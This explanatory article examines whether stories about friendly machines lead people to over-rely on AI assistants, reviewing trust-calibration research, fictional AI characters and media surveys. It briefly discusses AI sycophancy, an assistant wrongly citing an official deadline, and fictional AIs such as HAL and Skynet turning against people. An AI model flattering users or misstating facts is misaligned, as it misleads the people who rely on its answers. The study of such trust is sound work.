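# Do stories about friendly machines make people trust AI assistants too much?

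## What miscalibrated trust is and what the claim requires

AI assistants such as ChatGPT write fluently, but some of their answers are wrong. A person's trust in an assistant is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than the assistant's reliability warrants, so that they act on wrong answers or reject good ones. Fiction is one suspected cause of too much trust. Many people met thinking machines in films, comics and novels years before they used one, and in some of those stories the machine is a loyal friend. Audiences may have learned from these stories to expect goodwill from machines, and may check answers less as a result.

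Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, ask an assistant when applications for a grant close. It tells them both that the deadline is Friday, according to the agency's official notice. But the date on the notice is Wednesday. Ana plans to finish on Thursday evening and misses the deadline. Ben asks for the notice, opens it and finds the right date.

The case adapts an example from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of 489,283 real chatbot exchanges, all in English. In about three quarters of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of those answers. The remaining exchanges should not all be counted as cases like Ana's, because the logs do not show whether a user opened another browser tab. Biswas and Lin also did not score the answers as right or wrong, and accepting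 a correct date without checking it is not an error.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for Ana's mistake predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The review gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

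Trust, an attitude, should be kept separate from reliance, a behaviour, because people can rely on a machine for reasons other than trust. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Workload, time and confidence in one's own skill also play a part, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, noting that people also rely on a system to save time or to find out what it can do. Ana may have doubted the date but had no time to look it up. That would still be over-reliance, but stories about friendly robots would have had little to do with it.

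Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable that system is on the task at hand. The task matters because an assistant can be excellent at correcting grammar and poor at recalling deadlines, so a person who trusts it equally for both will misjudge at least one. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, trust hardly changes between a task the system does well and one it does badly.

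More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) build this point into their method in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's predictions about skin lesions, and measured how far their ratings were from the system's actual performance on the cases each person had seen. Participants had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, so a high score on a trust questionnaire is hard to interpret on its own. Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that such scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. To find that out, researchers have to observe what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

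### Two follow rates

The basic measures are two conditional probabilities. P(follow | AI wrong) is the share of wrong answers that a person follows, and it measures over-reliance. P(follow | AI right) is the share of right answers that the person follows, and 1 minus that share measures under-reliance. Here are made-up figures for one user and 100 answers.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
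|---|---|---|---|
| User follows | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| User does not follow | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

P(follow | AI right) is 68/80, or 0.85. P(follow | AI wrong) is 12/20, or 0.60. Although the user follows the assistant as often as it is right, 80% of the time, they accept more than half of its errors. Someone who followed 80% of the answers at random would have a rate of 0.80 in both cases, so this user has some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, though not much.

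Suppose the same user now becomes more trusting and follows 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The rates rise to 0.95 and 0.80. Under-reliance has fallen and over-reliance has grown, and whether that is a loss depends on what an error costs. If friendly stories have an effect, this is its likeliest form, a general readiness to say yes that lifts both rates together. An experiment that records only how often people follow correct advice would present the change as good news. (Signal detection analysis, a method for the later section on measurement, separates general readiness from the ability to discriminate.)

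Rates are also safer to compare than counts. If the original user gets a better assistant, with 95 right answers in 100, and both rates stay the same, the user follows three wrong answers instead of twelve without having become any more careful. Two populations could therefore follow different numbers of wrong answers simply because their assistants differ in quality.

The simple rates count a person as over-reliant even when they already believed the wrong answer the assistant gave, so the assistant may have changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis trace this weakness through the experiments they reviewed. Suppose that in five of the twelve bad cases above, the user had written down the same wrong answer beforehand, and that in the other fifteen cases where the assistant was wrong, the user had started with the right answer. The assistant then changed the user's answer from right to wrong in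 seven of those fifteen cases, a rate of 0.47. Researchers can make this correction only if they collect an answer before the user sees the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did.

The table is harder to apply to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. When a user asks whether to quit a job, there is no established correct answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is difficult to detect without such a benchmark. Sycophancy experiments, covered in a later section, therefore need another standard for what counts as a bad answer.

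### Ability, integrity and benevolence

People can trust the same adviser for different reasons. The usual account comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) distinguishes three reasons. Ability is the skills that let someone get results in a particular domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is how much the adviser seems to want to do good to the trusting person, apart from any selfish motive.

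Mayer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an employee looking for a mentor. One candidate may know the company thoroughly and have a spotless record but feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. Another may be devoted to the employee but not know whom to talk to, and could damage the employee's career while trying to help. The three grounds can vary independently, and benevolence alone is not enough for trust.

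Applying this to machines takes some care, because Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties whom others perceive as having a will of their own, and it is at least doubtful that a chatbot wants anything. Lee and See use parallel terms for automation: performance for ability, process for integrity, and purpose for benevolence. Purpose depends largely on what the designers meant the system to do. A user may believe that the company means well, or may attribute good intentions to the program itself, which is a form of anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to a machine). Expected benevolence, the belief that a machine means well, covers both cases.

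Friendly-machine narratives, stories in which a machine is benevolent towards people, bear most directly on this ground for trust. A robot that lets itself be damaged to protect a child vividly shows the audience its good intentions but gives them hardly any information about its error rate. Fictional robot friends also tend to be strong and clever, but so do robot villains, and the difference between them is whose side they are on.

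This is a problem for the claim, because Ana's wrong date was a failure of ability, and a well-meaning machine can still get dates wrong. Expecting benevolence could cause her error only if it also made the machine seem more competent, or made checking seem unnecessary or even rude. The claim fits flattery better, because anyone who receives praise has reason to ask what the praiser wants, and a user who is sure of the assistant's goodwill is less likely to ask. So if the claim is true at all, it needs fewer extra assumptions to explain trust in flattering answers than trust in false ones.

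One recent experiment gives reason to doubt the spillover. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued only against the experts. For some, the assistant used a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% in each group rejected it after the conversation. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people adopted its position, but emotional trust did not. The warm tone made no detectable difference to trust or decisions. However, the scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that people relied on the assistant too much. The researchers also measured trust only after the decision,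 and a warm tone in one conversation is a weak substitute for a childhood of robot stories. Participants rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm.

The other open question is when stories would affect trust. Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter little at the start of a relationship, because a newcomer has no evidence about it, and to matter more as the two parties get to know each other. Early trust depends more on propensity to trust, a general willingness to trust others that varies with upbringing and culture. Stories could plausibly affect trust at this stage by giving people a belief about the machine's intentions before their first conversation with it. Lee and See note that such predispositions matter most while a situation is ambiguous and fade as the relationship progresses. If so, any effect of fiction should be largest in new users, and studies of daily users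 may miss it.

### Four links

The claim that friendly stories make people trust AI assistants too much consists of four successive claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Studies that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Stories differ between people or countries | Studies of films, books and public talk; surveys of what people watch and read |
| Stories change expectations of machines | Media surveys, which show correlations; experiments that expose people to a story |
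| Expectations change trust | Framing experiments, which vary the description of one and the same system |
| Trust changes what people do with wrong or flattering answers | Experiments with known errors or deliberate flattery |

Cross-country surveys mostly compare expectations and trust, and cross-country experiments also compare behaviour, but neither can link the differences to stories without data on which stories people know. To test the whole claim, a study would have to vary, or at least measure, people's exposure to stories and then observe how the same people deal with an assistant's errors.

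Effects also shrink along a causal chain. Suppose that people whose exposure to friendly stories is one standard deviation higher have an expected benevolence 0.3 standard deviations higher, that trust rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected benevolence, and that reliance rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of trust. The last number is close to what Yazan and colleagues estimated for competence trust; the other two are invented and fairly generous. If stories work only by this route and the effects are linear, the total effect is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.018 standard deviations. A study would need about 24,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, so a null result in an experiment with a few hundred people would be weak evidence against it. An effect of that size would also hardly matter to any single user.

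The link between trust and behaviour may even be reversed for some people. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less and followed it more. People can also miss an error they are looking for because it seems plausible, even if no friendly story has influenced them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Letting users edit the agent's plans and supervise each step did not bring their trust into line with the results, and He and colleagues suspect that wrong plans looked convincing.

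To support the claim that stories make people trust AI assistants too much, evidence must show that stories raise trust past the right level, not only that they raise it. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and more than half of them were unwilling to trust AI. Where people reject good answers out of suspicion, a story that makes them more trusting could improve their calibration.

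### Why a difference between countries is not enough

Much of the popular case rests on comparing survey answers about AI from a country whose comics have kind robots with those from a country whose films have killer robots. But the countries also differ in many other ways, so their stories may not explain the different answers.

Wealth is the most obvious other explanation for differences in trust between countries. The Economics Observatory reports, from Ipsos polling for Stanford's AI Index 2025, that in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in richer countries were the most cautious, except in Singapore. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 47-country survey, likewise shows more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones. People in emerging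 economies also used AI more, had more training and had already seen more benefits, so the effects of wealth and experience are hard to separate. People who have benefited from a tool have a reason to trust it that has nothing to do with fiction.

Institutions also matter, but countries that trust their parliament more do not necessarily trust AI more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark and Romania. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, against 17.8% of Romanians. Yet their trust in AI was almost the same, at 3.8 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania on a seven-point scale. In the survey's pooled model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence that companies and governments develop and regulate it responsibly,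 with a coefficient of 0.62 against 0.11 for knowledge of AI. That confidence concerns the people behind AI, so films about friendly robots are not an obvious source of it.

Language could also distort comparisons between countries. An assistant may make more mistakes in Romanian than in English, in which case the same level of trust would be better calibrated in one country than in the other. The wording of an answer or a questionnaire can also sound more certain in one language than in another.

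Part of a gap in trust between two countries may also come from differences in who was surveyed. In the survey behind the Danish and Romanian trust scores, 56% of the Romanian respondents held a degree, compared with 45% of the Danes, and online panels in emerging economies tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people.

A country's reputation for friendly robots is weak evidence about whether stories affect trust in AI. Japan is the standard example of a culture with kind machines in its fiction, yet in opinion figures from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), it is regularly among the countries least inclined to agree with statements about AI, while Indonesia and China are among the most optimistic. This does not refute the claim about stories, because something else may lower Japanese answers. Lee and See cite a questionnaire of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents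 in which the Americans were more trusting of other people in general. A low general level of trust could hide a real effect of fiction, and rapid economic growth could produce optimism that looks like one.

Even if countries' stories perfectly matched their trust in AI, the pattern need not hold among the individuals in each country. Lucau and colleagues call this problem the ecological fallacy. In a trusting country, the people who grew up on robot stories could be the ones who check the deadline.

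## What stories say about friendly machines and how they could change trust

If friendly stories cause misplaced trust, some people must have grown up with kinder fictional machines than others. Journalists often assume this. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, for example, suggests that favourite stories may have kept people from seeing what AI really is. Researchers who have collected and sorted fictional machines find a less clear pattern, partly because a machine in a story can be kind to people and still be wrong or dangerous.

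### How friendly the machines are

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), a study from Japan, is the most explicit attempt to measure how friendly fictional AIs are. The researchers worked with six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors to collect 115 fictional AIs, of which 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States. Two experts rated the characters on five-point scales for traits such as friendliness, consciousness and human shape, and their ratings agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.86). A clustering method then grouped similar characters into four types.

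| Type | Characters | Example | Average friendliness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 46 | Astro Boy; the robots in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | The computer in *Inter Ice Age 4* | 0.58 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 0.56 |

The average score across all 115 characters is 0.73, so most of these machines are on good terms with people. The differences between the types are not statistically significant. Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity, belongs to one of the friendlier types because the method sorted characters by all their traits. It shares its network connections and fluent language with many harmless systems. HAL counts as a buddy because it helps to run a spaceship, not because it treats the crew well.

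The sample cannot show how often audiences meet a friendly machine, because the experts looked for influential and unusual characters and kept only the original where several were alike. Astro Boy would appear once even if fifty comics had copied him. Osawa and colleagues did not compare the friendliness of Japanese and American characters, although they had more than fifty of each.

A much larger collection gives a much less favourable picture of machines. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list moments in 824 films, series, novels and science books when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model also proposed alternative decisions, and people marked the ones they would accept. The fictional machine's actual decision was acceptable to people only 21.2% of the time. But this method favours bad behaviour, because plots depend on terrible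 decisions, and only 51 questions had human labels. The model also worked from memory and got some plots wrong. For example, it said Skynet launched its nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet, when in the film Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. The two results are compatible, since a character can be friendly for most of a story and still make a disastrous decision.

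In the announcement *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, the University of Tsukuba reports that its researchers examined films, animation, literature and games, and sorted fictional AIs by their relationship with people, as tools, supporters, companions or equal partners. The announcement doesn't give the number of works or the coding rules, so the framework is useful for describing these roles but not for measuring how common each one is. The Japanese version describes a shift from tools towards equal partners. However, Osawa and colleagues found human-like characters in every decade of a sample that starts in 1912, which does not suggest a steady progression.

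The roles could still affect how much people rely on an assistant. Someone who sees it as a tool can check its answer without hesitation, whereas checking up on a companion is slightly insulting, at least between people.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, and paired each of four hopes about AI with a fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity, and hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will fulfil their desires but fear that humans will stop needing each other, and hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up.

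A story that pairs a friendly machine with a warning is hard to label as friendly or hostile. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his operating system. Samantha is warm, funny and attentive. She is also talking to thousands of other people, is in love with hundreds of them, and eventually leaves. A researcher would rate Samantha as very friendly, yet a viewer could easily take the film as a warning against relying on something like her.

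### Kind machines that give bad help

Some of the best-known friendly machines appear in stories about help that goes wrong. Asimov's robots obey three laws: they must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two. As Osawa and colleagues point out, most of the stories in *I, Robot* involve behaviour that nobody could predict from the laws alone, even though the laws might seem to make the robots safe to rely on. The plot of "Liar!", published in 1941, is a fair description of sycophancy. A mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them and the robot must not cause harm, and the results are disastrous.

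In Shinichi Hoshi's Japanese short story "Bokko-chan", a bar owner builds a beautiful robot hostess that does little more than echo what customers say, and the customers adore it. In *Doraemon*, a robot cat from the future looks after a hapless boy, Nobita. Doraemon means well, but in a typical episode Nobita borrows one of his gadgets, gets greedy with it and ends up in worse trouble.

So a story about a friendly machine can lead people to expect more benevolence from machines while also teaching them to be cautious about the help machines give. Counting friendly characters would miss that caution.

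### A robot-loving Japan and a fearful West

In *Culture shock in the robot age*, Cross cites a slogan by the writer Thomas Ramge that sums up the popular contrast between countries: Europeans see robots as enemies, Americans as servants, the Chinese as colleagues and the Japanese as friends. Cross and two colleagues reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots, and Cross doubts that research supports such strict divisions.

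In Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal describes Japan as the place where stories about AI differ most from those in the English-speaking West, with a tradition of befriending machines throughout the 20th century. She contrasts Doraemon and Astro Boy with *The Terminator*, Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and *I, Robot*, the films that had most influenced the British public according to a survey. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) also uses Doraemon, Astro Boy and the Terminator as examples, as does much of the other writing on the subject. These two cartoons and one film are a small sample of two countries' fiction.

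The British list is also less frightening than it looks. *A.I.* is about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him. In *I, Robot*, a central computer tries to take over, but a robot helps stop it. In the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*, a Terminator protects a boy and sacrifices itself. American audiences also had R2-D2, WALL-E and Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Western stories about helpful machines date back to ancient Greece. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes the golden women who assist the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*, and Talos, a bronze giant who guards Europa on Crete. Western public discussion of AI is not uniformly gloomy either. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites an analysis of the *New York Times* in which coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

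Japanese writers have also imagined many menacing or manipulative machines. In Kobo Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4*, a forecasting computer ends up plotting against the scientist who built it. Satoshi Hase's *Beatless* is about humanlike machines that influence people through their looks and manner while a powerful AI predicts what people will do. At a conference in Tokyo, the computer scientist Hironori Kasahara presented Astro Boy as an example of the robot as friend, and also recalled that a scientist builds him to replace a son who died in a car accident. The scientist later sells him. The robot in this story is good, and a child might learn to distrust the humans instead.

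Takahashi (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence/Robots and Social Impacts*, traces Japanese AI narratives back to the 1920s and tries to move past "techno-orientalism", the habit of treating East Asia as an exotic high-tech opposite of the West. This East-West contrast also leaves out most of the world. Cave and Dihal's project on global AI narratives ran from 2018 to 2022 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the Centre, the resulting book, *Imagining AI*, has 25 chapters on how different regions and cultures picture intelligent machines. Dihal notes that Hollywood's stories spread with the technology, so a Japanese viewer may know both Skynet and Doraemon.

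The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Japan's most famous fictional robots are friends, while the most famous Western one is probably a killer. None of these studies counted friendly machines by the same rules in comparable samples from Japan and a Western country.

### Does animism explain the kind robots?

The usual explanation for Japan's friendly robots is religious. *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, an MIT Media Lab essay by Joi Ito, traces them to Shinto, in which spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and houses, and humans are not special. A robot is then one more being in the world. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, drew a similar conclusion from Buddhism and saw in Japan "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance".

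Yam and colleagues explain how religious traditions shape people's attitudes toward machines. Animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things and places, treats humans and machines as part of the same natural order. Judeo-Christian tradition sets humans apart from and above everything else, so people raised in it tend to see machines as outsiders. A clever machine then threatens both their jobs and their sense that humans are unique. Storytellers draw on these attitudes and pass them on.

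Shinto cannot by itself explain why friendly robots became dominant in Japan after the war, because the belief was already there before it. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, reports that popular Japanese images of the 1930s showed threatening robots arriving from abroad, though there were exceptions such as Gakutensoku, a gentle mechanical man that the biologist Makoto Nishimura built in 1928. Kenji Ito, in *Before Astroboy*, connects the change to postwar optimism about science, particularly atomic energy; Astro Boy's Japanese name means "mighty atom".

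Some of the tradition is also more recent than it seems. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, the organisers displayed mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867) as ancestors of the modern robot. Šabanović points out that the dolls were relatively obscure until the 1960s, when people revived them to answer the charge that Japan's technology came from elsewhere. By 2005 the economics ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a growth industry, and the friendly image helped to promote that policy at the Expo, which had about a hundred robots and more than 22 million visitors. Gray (2026) likewise describes Japanese public life as still adapting to robots, partly through grassroots programmes such as Robot Friendly.

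Another, simpler objection is that a thing with a spirit need not have a kind one. Animism might make it easier for people to accept a machine as a fellow being, but that does not mean they expect it to be kind, much less that they believe its answers are right.

Joi Ito argues instead that the Western fear of robots comes from slaveholders' fear of revolt. The 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", fits this explanation because its artificial workers rise up against their makers. But Karel Čapek wrote it in Prague, far from the plantations where slaveholders feared revolt. The slavery explanation is no better tested than the religious one.

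### Five ways a kind story could change reliance

Psychologists have proposed several processes through which absorbing many stories about kind machines could influence a person's conversation with an assistant. These processes would lead to different behaviour after the assistant makes a visible mistake. Yam and colleagues concede that most of the mechanisms in their account remain untested.

Cultivation is the slowest way stories could change trust. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed the theory in the 1970s to explain how years of television shape people's picture of the world. It concerns messages that recur across many programs, so a single film should matter little, and heavy viewers should differ from light ones. The next section covers surveys that test this prediction. If most of the machines someone sees on screen are helpful, that person should start out slightly more willing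 to rely on a real one. One wrong answer may make them rely less on that assistant, but it should barely change a general belief built up over decades. However, Yam and colleagues note that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, so a few stories about killer robots could outweigh many about helpful ones. If so, cultivation would explain Western wariness of robots better than Japanese warmth toward them.

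Becoming absorbed in a story can change people's beliefs within an evening. Absorbed people argue with the story less and tend to come away with beliefs that fit it, an effect psychologists call transportation. Someone who has just cried over WALL-E might therefore trust an AI assistant more that night. This effect predicts that people will rely on assistants more soon after the story, but only if they were absorbed in it. It predicts little about how they will react when an assistant makes an error, unless they learned from the story to forgive machines for their mistakes.

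Stories matter less if the theory of social responses to computers is right. Clifford Nass and others argued that people apply social rules such as politeness to any machine that behaves a little like a person, even when they know it has no feelings. A chatbot that says "I" and apologises should trigger these habits even in people who have never seen a robot film. Many users would then rely on the chatbot too much before its first error, and they might excuse that error as they would a friend's. Stories about friendly machines could also give the chatbot a familiar role, which might make doubting it feel rude, but most of the effect would come from the conversation.

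Some people also expect automation to be nearly perfect, because computers do not get tired or distracted. They rely heavily on a system until it fails, and then their trust collapses. This happens in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL belongs to a series of computers with a perfect record, and when it reports a fault that does not exist, the two astronauts who are awake start planning to disconnect it. HAL turns hostile, which suggests that frightening stories about brilliant machines could raise expectations of accuracy as much as stories about friendly ones do.

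People can be disappointed by a machine even if they never believed it was perfect or had any facts about it wrong. Yam and colleagues suggest disappointment as a reason why Japanese people, who see so many robots in the media, are not consistently fonder of robots than Westerners are. Real machines may fall short of the fictional ones. A user who hoped for Doraemon and got a clumsy talking speaker may give up on the speaker even for things it does well.

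| Mechanism | Effect of kind stories before the first visible error | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Slightly higher reliance after years of exposure | Trust in this assistant falls; the general belief barely moves |
| Absorption | Higher reliance for a while, in people the story gripped | No clear prediction |
| Social responses | Little added to a habit everyone has | Users excuse the error, and reliance falls slowly |
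| Near-perfect automation | Higher reliance if the fictional machine never errs | Steep fall, perhaps into under-reliance |
| Disappointment | Higher reliance | Lower reliance than among people who expected less |

### Three incompatible outcomes

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the same story could have opposite effects. Ana grew up on stories about kind robots and expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time. Ben expects 70%. The assistant is actually right 80% of the time. Suppose each starts as if they had already seen ten answers, nine of them right for Ana and seven for Ben, and updates their expectation by adding each new answer to the count.

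If the first answer they check is wrong, Ana's expectation drops to 9/11, or 82%, and Ben's to 7/11, or 64%. Ana has lost more trust than Ben, but she still has more. After 100 checked answers, 80 of them right, Ana expects 89/110 (81%) and Ben 87/110 (79%). The gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to less than two, so Ana's childhood stories no longer matter much. This supports the view that fiction has no effect once people can see how a machine behaves. *Metaphors of symbiosis* (Molesworth et al., 2025) treats science fiction films as templates for managers who have no direct experience of working with AI, and a template becomes less useful as experience builds up.

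Ana could have the same 90% expectation for a different reason. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never makes mistakes and a 20% chance that it is a bad one that is right half the time. A single error rules out the perfect assistant, so her expectation falls to 50%. The kind story has then led to under-reliance, because she trusts the assistant less than Ben does and far less than it deserves.

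Both versions assume that Ana sees the errors. If she trusts the assistant enough to check only ten of the hundred answers, and eight of those are right, the counting version puts her trust at 17/20, or 85%, which is still too high. A chatbot's wrong answers often look as good as its right ones, and she would discover a wrong deadline only after it had passed. High initial trust can keep people from finding the errors that would lower it, and then a story about a friendly machine leads to lasting over-reliance.

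How a mistake affects Ana's trust depends largely on the kind of trust the story has raised. If she trusts the assistant to mean well, as a *Doraemon* reader might, a wrong date barely reduces her trust, and she can forgive the mistake and carry on. The same mistake shocks her if she expected the assistant to be as competent as HAL when it works properly.

Stories could affect trust through so many mechanisms that any result is easy to explain after the fact. WTOP's *Humanoids dance and thread needles* (2026) reports Pew figures showing that people in Japan are less anxious about AI than Americans, which looks like an effect of stories about kind machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* cites an OECD report in which scepticism about generative AI is higher in Japan than elsewhere in Asia, which looks like disappointment when real AI falls short of those stories. Since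 the theory can be made to fit both findings but predicted neither, testing it would require researchers to state in advance which mechanism they expect, then follow the same people from before they first see an AI make an error to some time after.

### What audiences take from a story

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba treat the changing roles of fictional AI as a reflection of how people have understood and accepted real AI. When asked whether narratives affect how societies respond to new technology, Dihal answers "Yes, absolutely" and points to warmer attitudes to robots in countries such as Japan. Both inferences leave out how audiences respond to the stories. A writer may make a robot kind because the plot needs a sidekick, because a publisher wants another hit or, as with Astro Boy, because the country is excited about atoms. Writers can have any of these reasons even if their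 readers don't believe that machines are kind.

Specialists also made the friendliness ratings, and two experts can agree that a character is friendly even if a ten-year-old finds it creepy. Of the 115 characters that Osawa and colleagues collected, 93 first appeared in novels that many chatbot users have never read.

Figures on how many people have seen stories about AI are only weak evidence of how those stories affect trust. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but this figure doesn't separate fiction such as *Her* from a video of someone's chatbot. It also cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. But people can see a film without believing it, and those who already like robots probably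 choose more films about them. Viewers can also draw different lessons from the same story. One child might learn from an episode of *Doraemon* that a machine friend will always help, and another that it is best to leave the gadgets alone.

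## Surveys that link films and television to views of robots and AI

Researchers can ask people which fictional machines they know and what they think of real ones. Most of these surveys draw on cultivation theory. The older surveys cover robots and predate chatbots. The newer ones cover AI, and their results vary much more.

### Film robots and real robots

In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 older adults (average age 66) to recall up to three films that featured a robot. People who recalled more film robots were less anxious about real ones. The researchers suggest that this anxiety affects whether people expect a robot to be easy to use and whether they intend to buy one.

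Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* found that people who recalled more robots from films tended to have more positive attitudes toward robots, whatever the recalled robots were like, and *The Terminator* was among the films whose robots were recalled most. If kind stories were responsible for these attitudes, the robots' friendliness should have mattered more. People did feel better about robots if the ones they remembered looked human or had aroused their sympathy, as WALL-E tends to. But someone who already likes machines will feel sorrier for WALL-E, so the positive attitude may have come before the sympathy.

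The measure of exposure is also crude. Of the 379 respondents, 160 named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three. The comparison therefore includes nobody who couldn't name a film, and it treats a person who has seen three robot films like a person who has seen fifty. Naming films also depends partly on memory. In a group aged 60 to 86, people with better memories may name more films and also feel less nervous about learning to use a new device.

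In a related 2020 study, Jaime Banks reported that the robot characters people recalled had little connection with their mental models of real robots (their ideas of what robots are and how they work). Sympathy for those characters, however, was associated with people's social judgments of real robots. If fiction is responsible, it may affect whether a robot seems like good company more than what people believe it can do. That would fit an effect on expected benevolence better than one on expected competence.

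*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) surveyed 287 people using a checklist of twelve films, which relies less on memory. Of these people, 132 took part at a London event where the audience dresses up and explores film sets before the screening, and the other 155 took part online. Everyone also filled in an 11-item questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were, with a correlation of −0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Again, the link covered films with hostile robots as well as friendly ones.

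Riek and colleagues also looked at each film separately. Only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all portray their robots favourably, had a significant link with attitudes, and the correlations were only 0.12 or 0.13. The researchers report a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are many tests, but their test statistics match uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. With twelve films, the corrected threshold would be about 0.004, and all three p-values are well above it.

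### Science fiction viewing and opinions of AI

The survey with the strongest design questioned the same Americans twice, six months apart. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. The researchers scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it.

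Science fiction viewing by itself predicted neither support in March nor the change by autumn. Among people who started with the same attitude, those who watched science fiction nearly every day later scored about 0.06 points higher than those who hardly ever did. The margin of error ran from roughly −0.12 to +0.24, so a large effect over those months is unlikely. For technology news, the same difference was 0.30 points. News stories at the time more often presented AI as a force for progress (55%) than as a danger (33%).

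Viewing was linked to support in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Fans who often talked about technology were less supportive than fans who never did, at 1.77 against 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news reinforces the friendly portrayals, while people are more likely to talk about the menacing ones. They did not ask which films people watched or discussed, so both explanations are guesses. Together, the combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support.

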